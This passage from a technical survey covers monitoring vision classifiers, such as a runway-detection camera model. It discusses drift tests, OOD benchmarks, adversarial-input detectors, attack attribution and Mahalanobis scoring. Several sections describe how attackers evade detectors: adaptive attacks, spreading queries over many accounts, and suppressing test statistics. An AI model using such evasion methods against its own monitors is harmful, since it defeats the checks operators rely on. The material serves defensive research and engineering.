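Smaller shifts take more images to detect, so they require longer windows. The table shows how many images a test of mean brightness needs to detect a shift 90% of the time, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per test. It is based on ten landings a day and counts only one image per landing, because images from the same approach are too similar to be treated as independent.

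| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Images needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | Less than a day |
| 1 | 21 | 2 days |
| 0.5 | 84 | 8 days |
| 0.25 | 335 | 34 days |

A long window also reacts more slowly to large changes, because the old images in it dilute the new ones. With a window of 335 images, a shift of two standard deviations would take about 42 landings to detect instead of 6. Operators can run short and long windows side by side, but each extra test adds false alarms, and a single window tested after every landing would already produce three or four a year.

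A conformal test martingale removes the need to choose a window. It ranks the OOD score of each new input among all earlier scores to get a p-value, breaking ties at random. If the inputs are exchangeable, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test starts with a value S₀ = 1, called its capital, and multiplies it after each input by a betting function g:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ · g(pₜ), for example with g(p) = 1/(2√p)

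This function averages exactly 1 over evenly spread p-values, so the expected capital stays at 1 as long as nothing changes. If the alarm goes off when the capital reaches 100, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, however long the system runs. A single p-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by only 1.58, but eleven in a row raise it from 1 to above 150.

The main weakness is that the capital usually shrinks during quiet periods, because rare large gains keep its average at 1. After 100 ordinary inputs, it is typically about four billionths, and an alarm then takes 53 p-values of 0.1 instead of 11. Operators can reset the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but the guarantee then covers the average time between false alarms, not the whole life of the system. Gradual change is also hard to detect, because each new score joins the ranking and makes later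 ones look more normal.

### Results on current benchmarks

Researchers often use OpenOOD, a software library with standard test sets, to compare single-input detectors. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) explains that OpenOOD divides these sets into near-OOD images, which show new classes similar to the known ones, and far-OOD images, such as handwritten digits or textures given to a classifier of ordinary photographs. *OpenHAIV* (2025) describes OpenOOD-VLM, an extension for vision-language models, which match images with text.

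Detectors do much worse on a newer test set. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched ImageNet's validation images for mislabelled ones that show none of its 1,000 classes. One image labelled as an electric ray shows a Denison barb, a different fish. They found 655 such images and tested each of 21 detectors with each of eight classifiers. Even the best pair missed 64% of the images.

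A detector's measured miss rate depends heavily on the choice of test images. For one of these classifiers, the best detector missed 1% of a set of plant images, 17% of a carefully checked set called NINCO, and 65% of the new set. In older sets, the OOD images come from other sources, and detectors may rely on differences in how people collected them. The new set avoids that problem, but its images had already misled human annotators, so they are probably harder than most unfamiliar images a deployed classifier receives.

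Vision-language models did somewhat better when Rozumnyi and colleagues gave them names of things outside the 1,000 classes to compare with each image. The best model missed 51% of the images of unfamiliar objects when a language model had suggested the names, and 6% when it was given the objects' correct names. The model's features could therefore separate most of these images, but engineers would have to know in advance which unfamiliar objects to expect.

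People also find it hard to decide which images are OOD. In an earlier project, annotators marked 474 ImageNet images as showing none of the dataset's classes. When Rozumnyi and colleagues had people recheck these images, they found a valid ImageNet object in 197 (42%).

The ranking of detectors also depends on how developers trained the model. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of training method and detector explained another 21%, far more than either factor alone. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, and then declined slightly.

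SCALE, a detector that rescales the network's internal activations, had the best average rank, but its results varied widely between models. Training methods that blend images change the activation patterns it relies on. GRAM, a detector from 2020 that uses statistics from several layers, ranked second and varied less. For models with unusual training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend either using detectors based on distances or feature statistics, or running a separate test on the model in question. Their comparison used some OOD images to tune the detectors' settings, which engineers may not be able to do for conditions they haven't anticipated. Most of these detectors are also designed for classifiers, and Dario and colleagues point out that few methods exist for object detectors such as the one that finds runways.

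### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin and colleagues object to using OOD detection as a stand-in for error detection because a detector can do well on these benchmarks and still miss many of a model's errors. In their simulation, a perfect OOD detector missed errors and also rejected many correct answers on brightened, blurred, pixelated or attacked images.

The share of a classifier's errors that an OOD detector can catch depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar data. A classifier with 95% accuracy makes 500 errors on 10,000 familiar images. If operators add 10,000 images of new classes, the classifier mislabels all of them, and a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. If they add only 100, the detector catches 100 of 600, or 17%.

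Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors on the same data. Outside-the-Box, an earlier bounding-box method, caught the largest share of model errors, but it was not clearly better than the others at separating OOD from normal images. An engineer who relied on an OOD benchmark might therefore choose a detector that misses more model errors.

Krumpl and colleagues found an even sharper contrast on normal ImageNet images. The largest softmax probability separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.63 for the nearest-neighbour distance and 0.50, no better than chance, for GRAM, one of their best OOD detectors.

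Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also argue that a monitor should reject whatever the deployed model gets wrong, whether the cause is a new class or a change in appearance. Engineers usually fit a detector to all of the training images, including those that the model misclassifies. As a small step toward catching more of the model's errors, Guérin and colleagues suggest leaving the misclassified images out. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. With the Outside-the-Box detector, this change raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%. The share of alarms that were correct stayed at 68% on average, although a statistical test found a slight decline.

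Safety engineers have a reason to reject unfamiliar inputs even when the model might be right. Hodge and colleagues point out that safety guarantees no longer hold once a system leaves its operational design domain (ODD). Dario and colleagues likewise set cut-offs on image properties because they don't trust the model where it has seen little or no training data. A test set can establish an error rate only for the conditions it covers. Monitors that detect errors have the same limitation, since engineers usually set their thresholds on familiar data too.

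The two positions differ on what to do with a correct answer that nobody had grounds to expect. Guérin and colleagues count rejecting it as a loss, and their brightness test shows how large that loss can be. At double brightness, where accuracy was still 80%, rejecting every image would discard four correct answers for every error avoided. Engineers who have labelled images from such conditions can measure this loss and decide whether to accept it. They cannot measure it in conditions they have never tested, and there rejecting the input seems the more defensible default if the system has a safe fallback. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs does not prevent errors on familiar images, so the layer still needs a monitor that checks for errors directly.

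## Detecting adversarial inputs

An attacker can search for inputs that stay below a monitor's threshold, so detectors for adversarial inputs look for traces of the attack itself, such as a prediction that changes after slight blurring or a long series of almost identical queries. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to remove those traces too.

### Kinds of adversarial input

An adversarial input x′ = x + δ satisfies ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x), where f is the model and p specifies how to measure the size of the change δ. The L∞ size is the largest change to any one pixel value, the L2 size is the straight-line distance between the two images, and the L0 size is the number of values that differ. If an attacker shifts 100 values by 8 of the 255 brightness levels each, the L∞ size is 8/255, the L2 size is about 0.31 and the L0 size is 100.

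This definition suits digital perturbations, which are small changes to the image data made by an attacker who can access it before the model receives it. A physical patch is a printed pattern placed in the scene. It can change the pixels it covers by any amount, so researchers limit its area instead. *Resilience and Security of Deep Neural Networks Against Intentional and Unintentional Perturbations* (Sayyed, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also mentions attacks that use shadows, raindrops and laser beams. Attackers may target a monitor instead of the model. Karunanayake and colleagues describe attacks that make an OOD detector accept an unfamiliar image or reject a familiar one.

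In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design and weights, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the answers. A black-box attacker may probe the model repeatedly, using each answer to choose the next slightly altered input. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports that this can take tens of thousands of very similar queries if the model returns only a class name. Attackers can also train a substitute model and attack that, because inputs that fool one network often fool another.

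### Comparing predictions before and after a transformation

A small perturbation often depends on exact pixel values, so simplifying the image may remove it while leaving the object recognisable. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) turns this idea into a detector. For colour images, the monitor makes three copies of the input. One has fewer colour levels, one replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and one averages similar patches from a wider area. The classifier processes the original and each copy, and the monitor adds up the differences between their softmax probabilities:

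score = Σᵢ |pᵢ(original) − pᵢ(copy)|

The score runs from 0 for identical predictions to 2 for completely different ones. The monitor takes the largest of the three scores and raises an alarm if that score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set in advance so that no more than 5% of the clean images used for setup exceed it. Suppose a two-class model gives probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90 for the original and 0.85 and 0.15 for the smoothed copy. The score is 1.5, which is above the 1.14 threshold used for CIFAR-10.

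The method caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. False-alarm rates were 4%, 5% and 8%, respectively. At 8%, a camera recording 30 frames a second would cause more than two false alarms a second on average.

The detection rates are averages over up to eleven attacks, and some attacks were much harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, the monitor detected only 21% of successful adversarial images made with the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest and simplest attacks. The team suspects that the simplification does not remove the method's larger changes to the image. It probably would not remove a printed patch either, since a patch covers many neighbouring pixels.

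Engineers need only clean images to set the threshold and don't have to retrain the model. But each transformed copy requires another pass through the network. The team also chose its combination of transformations by comparing results on the same attacks it used for its reported results, so detection rates may be lower against other attacks.

### Testing internal features

Another family of detectors checks whether an image's features fit the class that the model predicted. If an attacker has altered a picture of a cat until the model answers "dog", the features may still differ from those of real dogs. One such test, called kernel density estimation, stores the feature vectors z(s) of n clean training images from the predicted class and computes

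K(x) = (1/n) Σₛ exp(−‖z(x) − z(s)‖² / σ²)

The constant σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. When K(x) is low, few training images of that class have features similar to those of x, and the monitor raises an alarm. The test needs access to the network's internal values, but no examples of attacks.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) rebuilt this test and found that it worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images had a higher K than the originals, so the test scored them as more normal. Maximum mean discrepancy, a drift test on groups of images, also failed to separate 100 adversarial MNIST digits from clean ones, or even 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images from clean ones.

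Engineers can instead train a second network to recognise attacks from the first network's internal values. Training it requires adversarial examples, and it may learn to recognise only the attacks in its training set. One such detector caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false-alarm rate of 28%.

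They also found that some apparent signs of an attack are artifacts of the dataset. One detector seemed to work on MNIST because the pixels around the border of a clean digit are almost always black, and attacks changed them slightly. This difference between clean and attacked images disappeared on CIFAR-10.

### Watching the history of queries

Repeated probing can't be detected from a single image, so *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries. The detector converts each query into a short list of numbers, stores the list, and measures the distance from each new query to its nearest neighbours in the store. Small distances suggest that somebody is testing variations of one image, and the operator can then block the account.

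This requires the operator to store queries and link them to accounts, and an attacker can respond by opening more accounts. The original detector clears its history after every alarm because comparing queries takes a lot of computation (*Blacklight*, 2020). With a history of k queries, it can raise at most one alarm every k + 1 queries (*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, 2022). If k is 50, an attack with 10,000 queries causes at most 196 alarms, and an attacker with enough accounts can continue after each one. *Blacklight* instead compares compact fingerprints of image segments across all accounts, so spreading the queries over several accounts no longer hides them.

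A query-history detector cannot detect an attack being prepared on a substitute model, because the target model receives only the finished image. It may also flag harmless repetition as probing. Lee and colleagues give the example of frames from a surveillance camera, and a runway camera would produce similar sequences on every approach. Raising the similarity needed for an alarm reduces false alarms but lets more attack queries through. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these detectors. Query-history detection seems better suited to an online service with many separate users than to a camera on an aircraft.

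### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A test on fixed attacks uses inputs that researchers generated without considering the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If engineers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive test.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against attackers who did not know that a detector existed, attackers who knew its type but not its exact settings, and attackers who knew everything about it. Six detectors performed much worse than their developers had believed, even against attackers who were unaware of them. Attackers with full knowledge defeated all ten. Five detectors made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets.

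The most resistant detector measured how much predictions varied under dropout, much like the Monte Carlo dropout used to estimate uncertainty. The first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. Testing only that attack would have made the detector look fairly robust, but a redesigned attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the redesigned attack needed changes about five times as large as on an unprotected model, but people still could not see them.

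Adaptive tests later became common, but many were too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) examined thirteen published defences, some of which were detectors. Almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still got past every defence using known techniques. A common mistake was to reuse an attack designed for an older defence without adapting it. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the paper concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

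Feature squeezing has a similar history. Its developers tested it against an adaptive attack only on MNIST, where the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time when they limited the changes to a commonly used size. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) then reported that stronger attacks could evade it with little visible distortion. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness against the attacks that matter for deployed systems handling both images and text.

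### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting altered images is closely related to classifying them correctly, although detection might seem much easier because the model only has to decline to answer. One can turn a model with a robust detector into a robust classifier that tolerates changes half as large, but this classifier would be too slow to use.

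Suppose the detector is robust for an image x up to a distance ε. The model then labels x correctly, and for every image within ε of x it either gives the same label or rejects the image. An attacker submits x̂, which lies within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, the model's label is correct. If it rejects x̂, the new classifier searches the images within ε/2 of x̂ until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

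The search must have at least one solution, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image x′, but by the triangle inequality

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Since x′ is within ε of x and the detector accepts it, its label must also be right. The classifier is slow because nobody knows how to do this search efficiently for a neural network.

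Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust up to ε. The detector rejects any image within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently.

Researchers can use Tramèr's proof to check whether a claimed detection rate is plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector was paired with a model that misclassified 5% of clean images. The detector missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks within an L2 distance of 4 and raised false alarms on at most 20% of clean images. These failures affect at most 44% of images even if they never overlap, so the system handles at least 56% correctly. The proof then implies that a slow classifier could be right on at least 56% of images under any change up to a distance of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of was right on 10%, so the adaptive attack in the original test was probably too weak.

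For 12 of the 14 detectors he examined, including feature squeezing, the published results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as evidence about all attacks. Results with mathematical guarantees, by contrast, fit the theory closely. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for L∞ changes up to 4/255, and a detector had 37% for changes up to 8/255.

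This does not prove that the 12 claims are false, because a slow classifier might be easier to build than a fast one. Tramèr gives reasons to doubt this, but no proof. The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and research suggests that a shortage of data, not of computing power, limits robust classifiers. A claim can also pass Tramèr's check and still be wrong. The detector in *The Odds are Odd* (2019) was one of the two that passed, but Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated it.

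The proof also does not rule out useful detectors. Some may catch careless attackers who use standard methods, and a detector that is robust only to very small changes would not imply a breakthrough. The proof does not cover physical patches because their area does not obey the triangle inequality. Two small patches in opposite corners can turn one image into another, but no single patch with their combined area could. The proof also does not cover query-history detectors, because they evaluate a sequence of inputs and it applies only to decisions about one input at a time.

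### Adaptive tests in 2026

Lee and colleagues tested a query-history detector that first looks for groups of similar queries, using random choices hidden from the attacker. It then checks whether the class probabilities for these queries depend on one another over time, as they should if the attacker uses each answer to choose the next query. The team expects no such dependence in ordinary video.

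In the paper's tests, the detector caught every attack sequence with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for other leading detectors. It also withstood OARS, an adaptive attack on similarity-based detectors, but that doesn't show how the check on class probabilities would perform against an attack designed to disguise those probabilities. The assumption about video is also doubtful for a landing, because the runway grows steadily in the image and the model's probabilities may change steadily with it.

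Detectors that use internal features are also getting stricter tests. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a detector from one network to another, includes attacks that try to fool the classifier and the detector at the same time. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets a target false-alarm rate of 2% and tests a detector on new datasets and on attack methods that its developers did not use to choose its features. Testing on unfamiliar attacks shows whether the detector has learned to recognize only one attack, but not whether it can catch attacks designed to evade it.

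## Telling an attack from a natural change and identifying its kind

When a monitor raises an alarm, the best response depends on the cause. If fog hides the runway from an aircraft's camera, the aircraft needs a sensor that works in fog. If someone has altered the images, the operator also has to block the source of the images and keep the altered files as evidence. Attack attribution means inferring whether an anomaly is an attack, what kind of attack it is, and where it came from. It involves four questions, each of which needs different evidence.

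| Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Is it an attack or a natural change? | Statistics of a batch of inputs, other sensors, weather reports |
| Which family of attack is it? | The pattern of the perturbation |
| Which model or weakness did the attacker target? | Similarity to attacks on known models, earlier queries |
| Who sent it? | Access logs, records of where each input came from |

### Attack or natural change

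According to Sayyed and colleagues, deliberate changes to an image and natural ones such as fog can both cause covariate shift, so a general drift test may detect either without telling them apart. A test that distinguishes them has to measure something that attacks change more than weather does.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, propose two such measurements. They compare a batch of recent inputs with a reference set of clean ones, using the classifier's own features. Variance discrepancy (VD) compares how widely the features spread. For a set of images Z and a kernel k that gives identical images a similarity of 1, the spread is

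V(Z) = 1 − (average of k over all pairs of different images in Z)

VD is the squared difference between the two spreads. If the average similarity is 0.60 in the reference set and 0.45 in the batch, the spreads are 0.40 and 0.55, and VD is 0.15², or 0.0225. Zhou and colleagues found that maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) often misses a difference in spread because it responds mainly to shifts in the average features.

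Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) compares how stable image features are under random noise. Attacked images often lie close to a boundary where the model's answer changes, so a little noise may alter their features more than those of clean images. The software makes 200 noisy copies of each image and calculates the covariance matrix of the copies' features, which describes how much the features vary and which ones vary together. It then uses MMD to compare the batch's matrices with those of the reference set.

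The combined statistic is T = tᵀΣ⁻¹t, where t contains VD and PCD, and Σ describes how the two vary together on clean data. This gives less weight to information they share. A permutation test sets the threshold so that at most 5% of clean batches cause an alarm.

On CIFAR-10, the combined test detected every batch of 10 images that projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, had altered by up to 4/255. The best MMD-based test detected 75%. An attacker who also tried to keep the combined statistic low reduced the combined test's detection rate to 82% for batches of 10, but only to 99.8% for batches of 20. Against another adaptive attack, which also keeps its changes as small as possible, the combined test detected only 45% of batches, even with 50 images in each.

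These experiments compare attacked images with clean ones, but an operator needs to tell attacks from natural changes. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested the two statistics separately on a harmless shift, using CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10. VD flagged 9.75% of the harmless batches and PCD flagged 7.77%, compared with the intended 5%, and both flagged every attacked batch. When they raised the thresholds until each statistic flagged only 1% of the harmless batches, VD still detected 99.9% of the attacked batches and PCD 99.6%.

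This is encouraging, but CIFAR-10.1 is a mild shift, with no fog or blur added. In an artificial two-dimensional example, Zhou and colleagues moved points closer to the decision boundary without changing their spread. PCD rose from 0 to 1.6, while VD hardly changed. Fog could have a similar effect on runway images because it also makes them harder to classify, so a high PCD does not prove an attack.

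Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless shifts can trigger the test, since it only checks whether two distributions are equal. They suggest a threshold that tolerates an acceptable amount of natural change. A runway team would need batches of images affected by fog, rain, glare and dirty lenses to set this threshold, and a condition missing from those batches could still look like an attack.

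The test also performs poorly when an attacker alters only a few images in a batch. The table shows how often it raised an alarm when PGD had changed some of the images by up to 8/255.

| Share of attacked images | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

With 10 attacked images in a batch of 1,000, the detection rate was 7%, barely above the 5% allowed for false alarms. If the share of attacked images halves, detecting them as reliably requires an effective sample size about four times as large. The effective sample size is nm/(n + m) for n reference images and m images in the batch. The team used 100 reference images, so it would stay below 100 however large the batch was. Operators who want to detect rare attacks therefore need a larger reference set as well as larger batches.

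Evidence from outside the images may make it easier to tell an attack from a natural change. A weather report can confirm fog, and a dirty lens should affect one camera but not the one next to it. However, an attacker may wait for bad weather, or imitate it with artificial shadows or raindrops.

### Recognising the attack family

Different attack algorithms leave different patterns in the perturbation, but these are hard to detect from the image alone. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify images as clean or as the product of one of five attacks. On CIFAR-10, it was right 57.5% of the time when given only the image and 94.2% when also given the exact perturbation.

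A defender never has the exact perturbation, so the team estimated it by training another network to reconstruct the clean image and subtracting the result from the input. With this estimate, accuracy was again 94.2% on CIFAR-10, and it was 85.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and more varied images. Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was over 99% for PGD attacks, but only 66% and 58% for two versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that makes a wrong class score higher than the right one.

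A simpler method needs no trained reconstruction network. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (Nicholson and Emanuele, 2023) estimates the perturbation by compressing the image with JPEG, which tends to remove small perturbations, and subtracting the result from the uncompressed image. The experiments used five attacks, four of them at four strengths each, which made 17 classes. A classifier identified the correct class 85% of the time from the JPEG estimate and 99.4% of the time from the exact perturbation, compared with about 6% for random guessing. All of the attacks targeted a single undefended network, which makes the task easier than in deployment.

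The family of an attack may also reveal what access the attacker had. *PRAT* (Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of more than 180,000 images from 13 attacks in three families. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations, decision-based attacks use only its answers to repeated queries, and universal attacks apply one perturbation to many images. But a gradient-based pattern does not prove that someone stole the deployed model, since the attacker may have computed the perturbation on a substitute model.

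The decision-based family of attacks includes Gaussian blur, reduced contrast and random noise. Haze or a dirty or defocused lens can have much the same effect on an image. A classifier trained on this dataset might therefore mistake these conditions for an attack, so operators should rule out natural causes before using it.

These accuracy figures apply only to attacks in the classifiers' training data. A classifier with 17 labels must assign one of them to every input, including a new kind of attack or an image of fog. Nicholson and Emanuele discuss extending their method to unknown attacks. Until someone tests this, an operator should read the label as "most similar to this known attack".

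### Reconstructing the perturbation and finding the target

An estimate of the perturbation can be useful even if nobody recognises the attack. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, trained a network to remove perturbations from ImageNet images. A network trained only to match the clean pixels did poorly, because a reconstruction can look right to a person and still get the wrong label. They therefore also trained the network so that the reconstructed image would get the same label as the clean one, and the estimated perturbation, added to the clean image, would produce the same label as the attacked image.

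On attacks used in training, this raised the share of reconstructions with the right label from 43% to 86%. The table also shows results for attacks not used in training. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four attacks, the feature attack makes an image's internal features resemble those of another image, and the Wasserstein attack limits how far brightness moves between pixels.

| Attack | Reconstruction gets the clean image's label | Estimated perturbation reproduces the attack's label |
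|---|---|---|
| Familiar attacks | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| AutoAttack | 94.6% | 88.4% |
| Feature attack | 93.3% | 63.5% |
| Wasserstein attack | 97.5% | 37.5% |
| Adaptive attack on the reconstruction network | 36.3% | 57.1% |

These figures measure whether predictions agree, not whether anyone identified the attack correctly. For the Wasserstein attack, the network nearly always restored the right label, but its estimate of the perturbation usually failed to reproduce the attack, so the estimate would be weak evidence of what the attacker did. The adaptive attack reduced both figures, so a knowledgeable attacker can interfere with the investigation as well as the model.

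To find out which model an attacker targeted, Gong and colleagues compare the estimated perturbation with a library of attacks on known models. They apply each known attack i to the reconstructed clean image, estimate the resulting perturbation δᵢ in the same way, and choose the attack with the highest cosine similarity:

i* = argmaxᵢ cos(δ_new, δᵢ)

In Gong and colleagues' example, a PGD attack on the image classifier AlexNet most closely matched a PGD attack on VGG19. AlexNet was not in the library, and VGG19 had the most similar design of the models that were. The match is plausible, but it is only one example. They also found that perturbations from the fast gradient sign method had similar effects whichever model they targeted, so this attack probably reveals less about its target.

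A match with the deployed model would suggest that its weights had leaked, while a match with a public model would suggest that the attacker had prepared the attack on a substitute. The weakness that the attacker exploited is harder to identify. Souri and colleagues found that attack algorithms differ in which parts of the network and the image they affect, which could help engineers find it. If the attacker sent many queries, these may also reveal the attacker's goal. Gong and colleagues cite a method by Pang and colleagues (2020) that infers from queries which wrong answer an attacker wants.

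### Finding out who sent the input

Nicholson and Emanuele's classifier identifies an attack algorithm and its settings, not a person, though they hope the threat of attribution will deter attackers. Attack software is publicly available, and two people who use the same program with the same settings would leave the same kind of pattern. A 17-class classifier's output carries at most log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1 bits of information, while singling out one of a million accounts takes about 20 bits.

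The rest has to come from records. An online service can log the account, network address, time, model version and output for each input. If an attacker probed the service with similar queries, the log can link an account to those queries as well as to the final image. An attack prepared on a substitute model may leave only one suspicious entry in the log.

Logs can also make a batch test more sensitive by letting the operator test each account separately. Based on the results for mixed batches, the test by Zhou and colleagues would probably miss 10 attacked images among 1,000. If all 10 came from one account, they would form their own batch, and in the experiment with ordinary PGD the test caught every batch of 10 attacked images. However, one customer's normal images may all show the same product and differ from the reference set, so the operator might need separate reference data for each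 customer.

Zhou and colleagues also show how to calculate each input's contribution to the test statistics. When a batch contains inputs from many accounts, an investigator could look up the accounts behind the largest contributions. The limit on false alarms applies only to whole batches, so a high contribution is a reason to examine an account but does not prove that it took part in an attack.

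A runway camera has no user accounts, so investigators would instead need provenance, a record of where each image came from and what happened to it before it reached the model. If the camera attached a cryptographic signature to every image, a signature that no longer matched would mean the image had changed after signing, through tampering or a fault. If the signature matched but the detector failed, investigators could look for a cause in the scene or inside the camera, or for a weakness in the detector.

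Images from other aircraft could narrow the search further. A printed patch beside a runway could affect many of the aircraft that land there, whereas tampering with one aircraft's software could cause failures at every airport it visits. Such evidence points to a place or a component, but finding the attacker may still depend on maintenance records or security cameras. Records can be misleading because attackers steal accounts and may alter any log they can reach, so an operator should store copies of the logs on a separate system.

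### The effects of a wrong attribution

If operators mistake a natural change for an attack, they may block a harmless source just when they need its data. If they disconnect a camera because of fog, for example, they lose the images it could provide once the fog clears. Meanwhile, the security team looks for an intruder, and nobody cleans the lens or collects the training images the model lacks. If operators blame a particular account, an innocent customer loses access, possibly one whose password was stolen.

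Such mistakes may be common even with an accurate test, because attacks are probably much rarer than natural changes. Suppose 1,000 alarms come from natural changes and 10 from attacks. A test that recognises every attack but mislabels 1% of the natural changes as attacks would label 20 alarms as attacks, and half of those labels would be wrong.

If operators mistake an attack for a natural change, switching to another sensor may prevent immediate harm, but the attacker keeps their access and can try again. The system may also overwrite the original images and logs before anyone realises they matter. Worse, engineers may add the altered inputs to the reference set as examples of a new normal condition, which would make the next attack of the same kind harder to detect.

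Operators can undo some of these mistakes more easily than others. They can restore a blocked account or a lost camera, although even seconds without the camera may matter during an approach. They cannot recover deleted evidence, so it seems sensible to save the input, the monitors' scores and the relevant logs after every serious alarm, before anyone decides on the cause. This takes storage and may raise privacy concerns, but it does not depend on identifying the cause correctly.

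## One score for every anomaly, or several scores combined

An operator who investigates an alarm can study each monitor's score separately, but the supervisory layer has to accept or reject each output immediately. Engineers can base this decision on one score meant to respond to errors, unfamiliar inputs and attacks, or they can combine the scores of several specialised monitors.

### The Mahalanobis distance

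Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed an early detector for both OOD and adversarial inputs. It measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest class. Engineers pass the N training images through the finished network and compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c. They then compute one covariance matrix S for all classes, which describes how widely the features vary around their class mean and which ones vary together:

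S = (1/N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − μ_c(i)) (f(xᵢ) − μ_c(i))ᵀ

Here f(xᵢ) is the feature vector of image xᵢ, and c(i) is its class. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new image x is

D²(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The inverse matrix S⁻¹ adjusts the distance for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two independent features have variances of 1 and 25. An image 5 units from the nearest class mean in the first feature alone has a squared distance of 25, while an image 5 units away in the second alone has a squared distance of 1.

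The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution with the same covariance S. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing how it relates to softmax. If a share π_c of images belongs to class c, Bayes' rule makes the probability of class c proportional to

π_c exp(−½ (f − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ_c))

The exponent expands to −½fᵀS⁻¹f + μ_cᵀS⁻¹f − ½μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c. The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when one divides by the total to get probabilities. The other terms are linear in f, like the logits of a softmax classifier with weights S⁻¹μ_c. A softmax classifier is therefore compatible with Gaussian features, although this does not prove that a real network's features are Gaussian. The Mahalanobis distance keeps the cancelled term, which is useful for monitoring because it helps show when an image is far from every class.

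Lee and colleagues made two additions. Before scoring an input, they change it slightly to reduce its distance, which they found separates normal and OOD images better. They also measure the distance at several layers and combine the results in a weighted sum. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, learns the weights from examples of normal and abnormal inputs. In one test, they gave a CIFAR-10 network pictures of house numbers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images. The largest softmax probability detected 32% of the house numbers, the plain distance detected 55%, and the distance with both additions detected 96%.

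The weights depend on which anomalies engineers use to fit them. In the main OOD tests, Lee and colleagues fitted them using 1,000 images from the same source as the test images. When they instead used adversarial images from the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack, the detection rate for house numbers given to a CIFAR-100 network fell from 92% to 42%. Weights fitted to this attack worked better on other attacks. On CIFAR-10, they detected the Carlini–Wagner attack with an AUROC of 0.94, close to the 0.96 from weights fitted to that attack. The same method can therefore be used for both kinds of anomaly, but the best results came from a separate set of weights for each.

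### Tests across many layers

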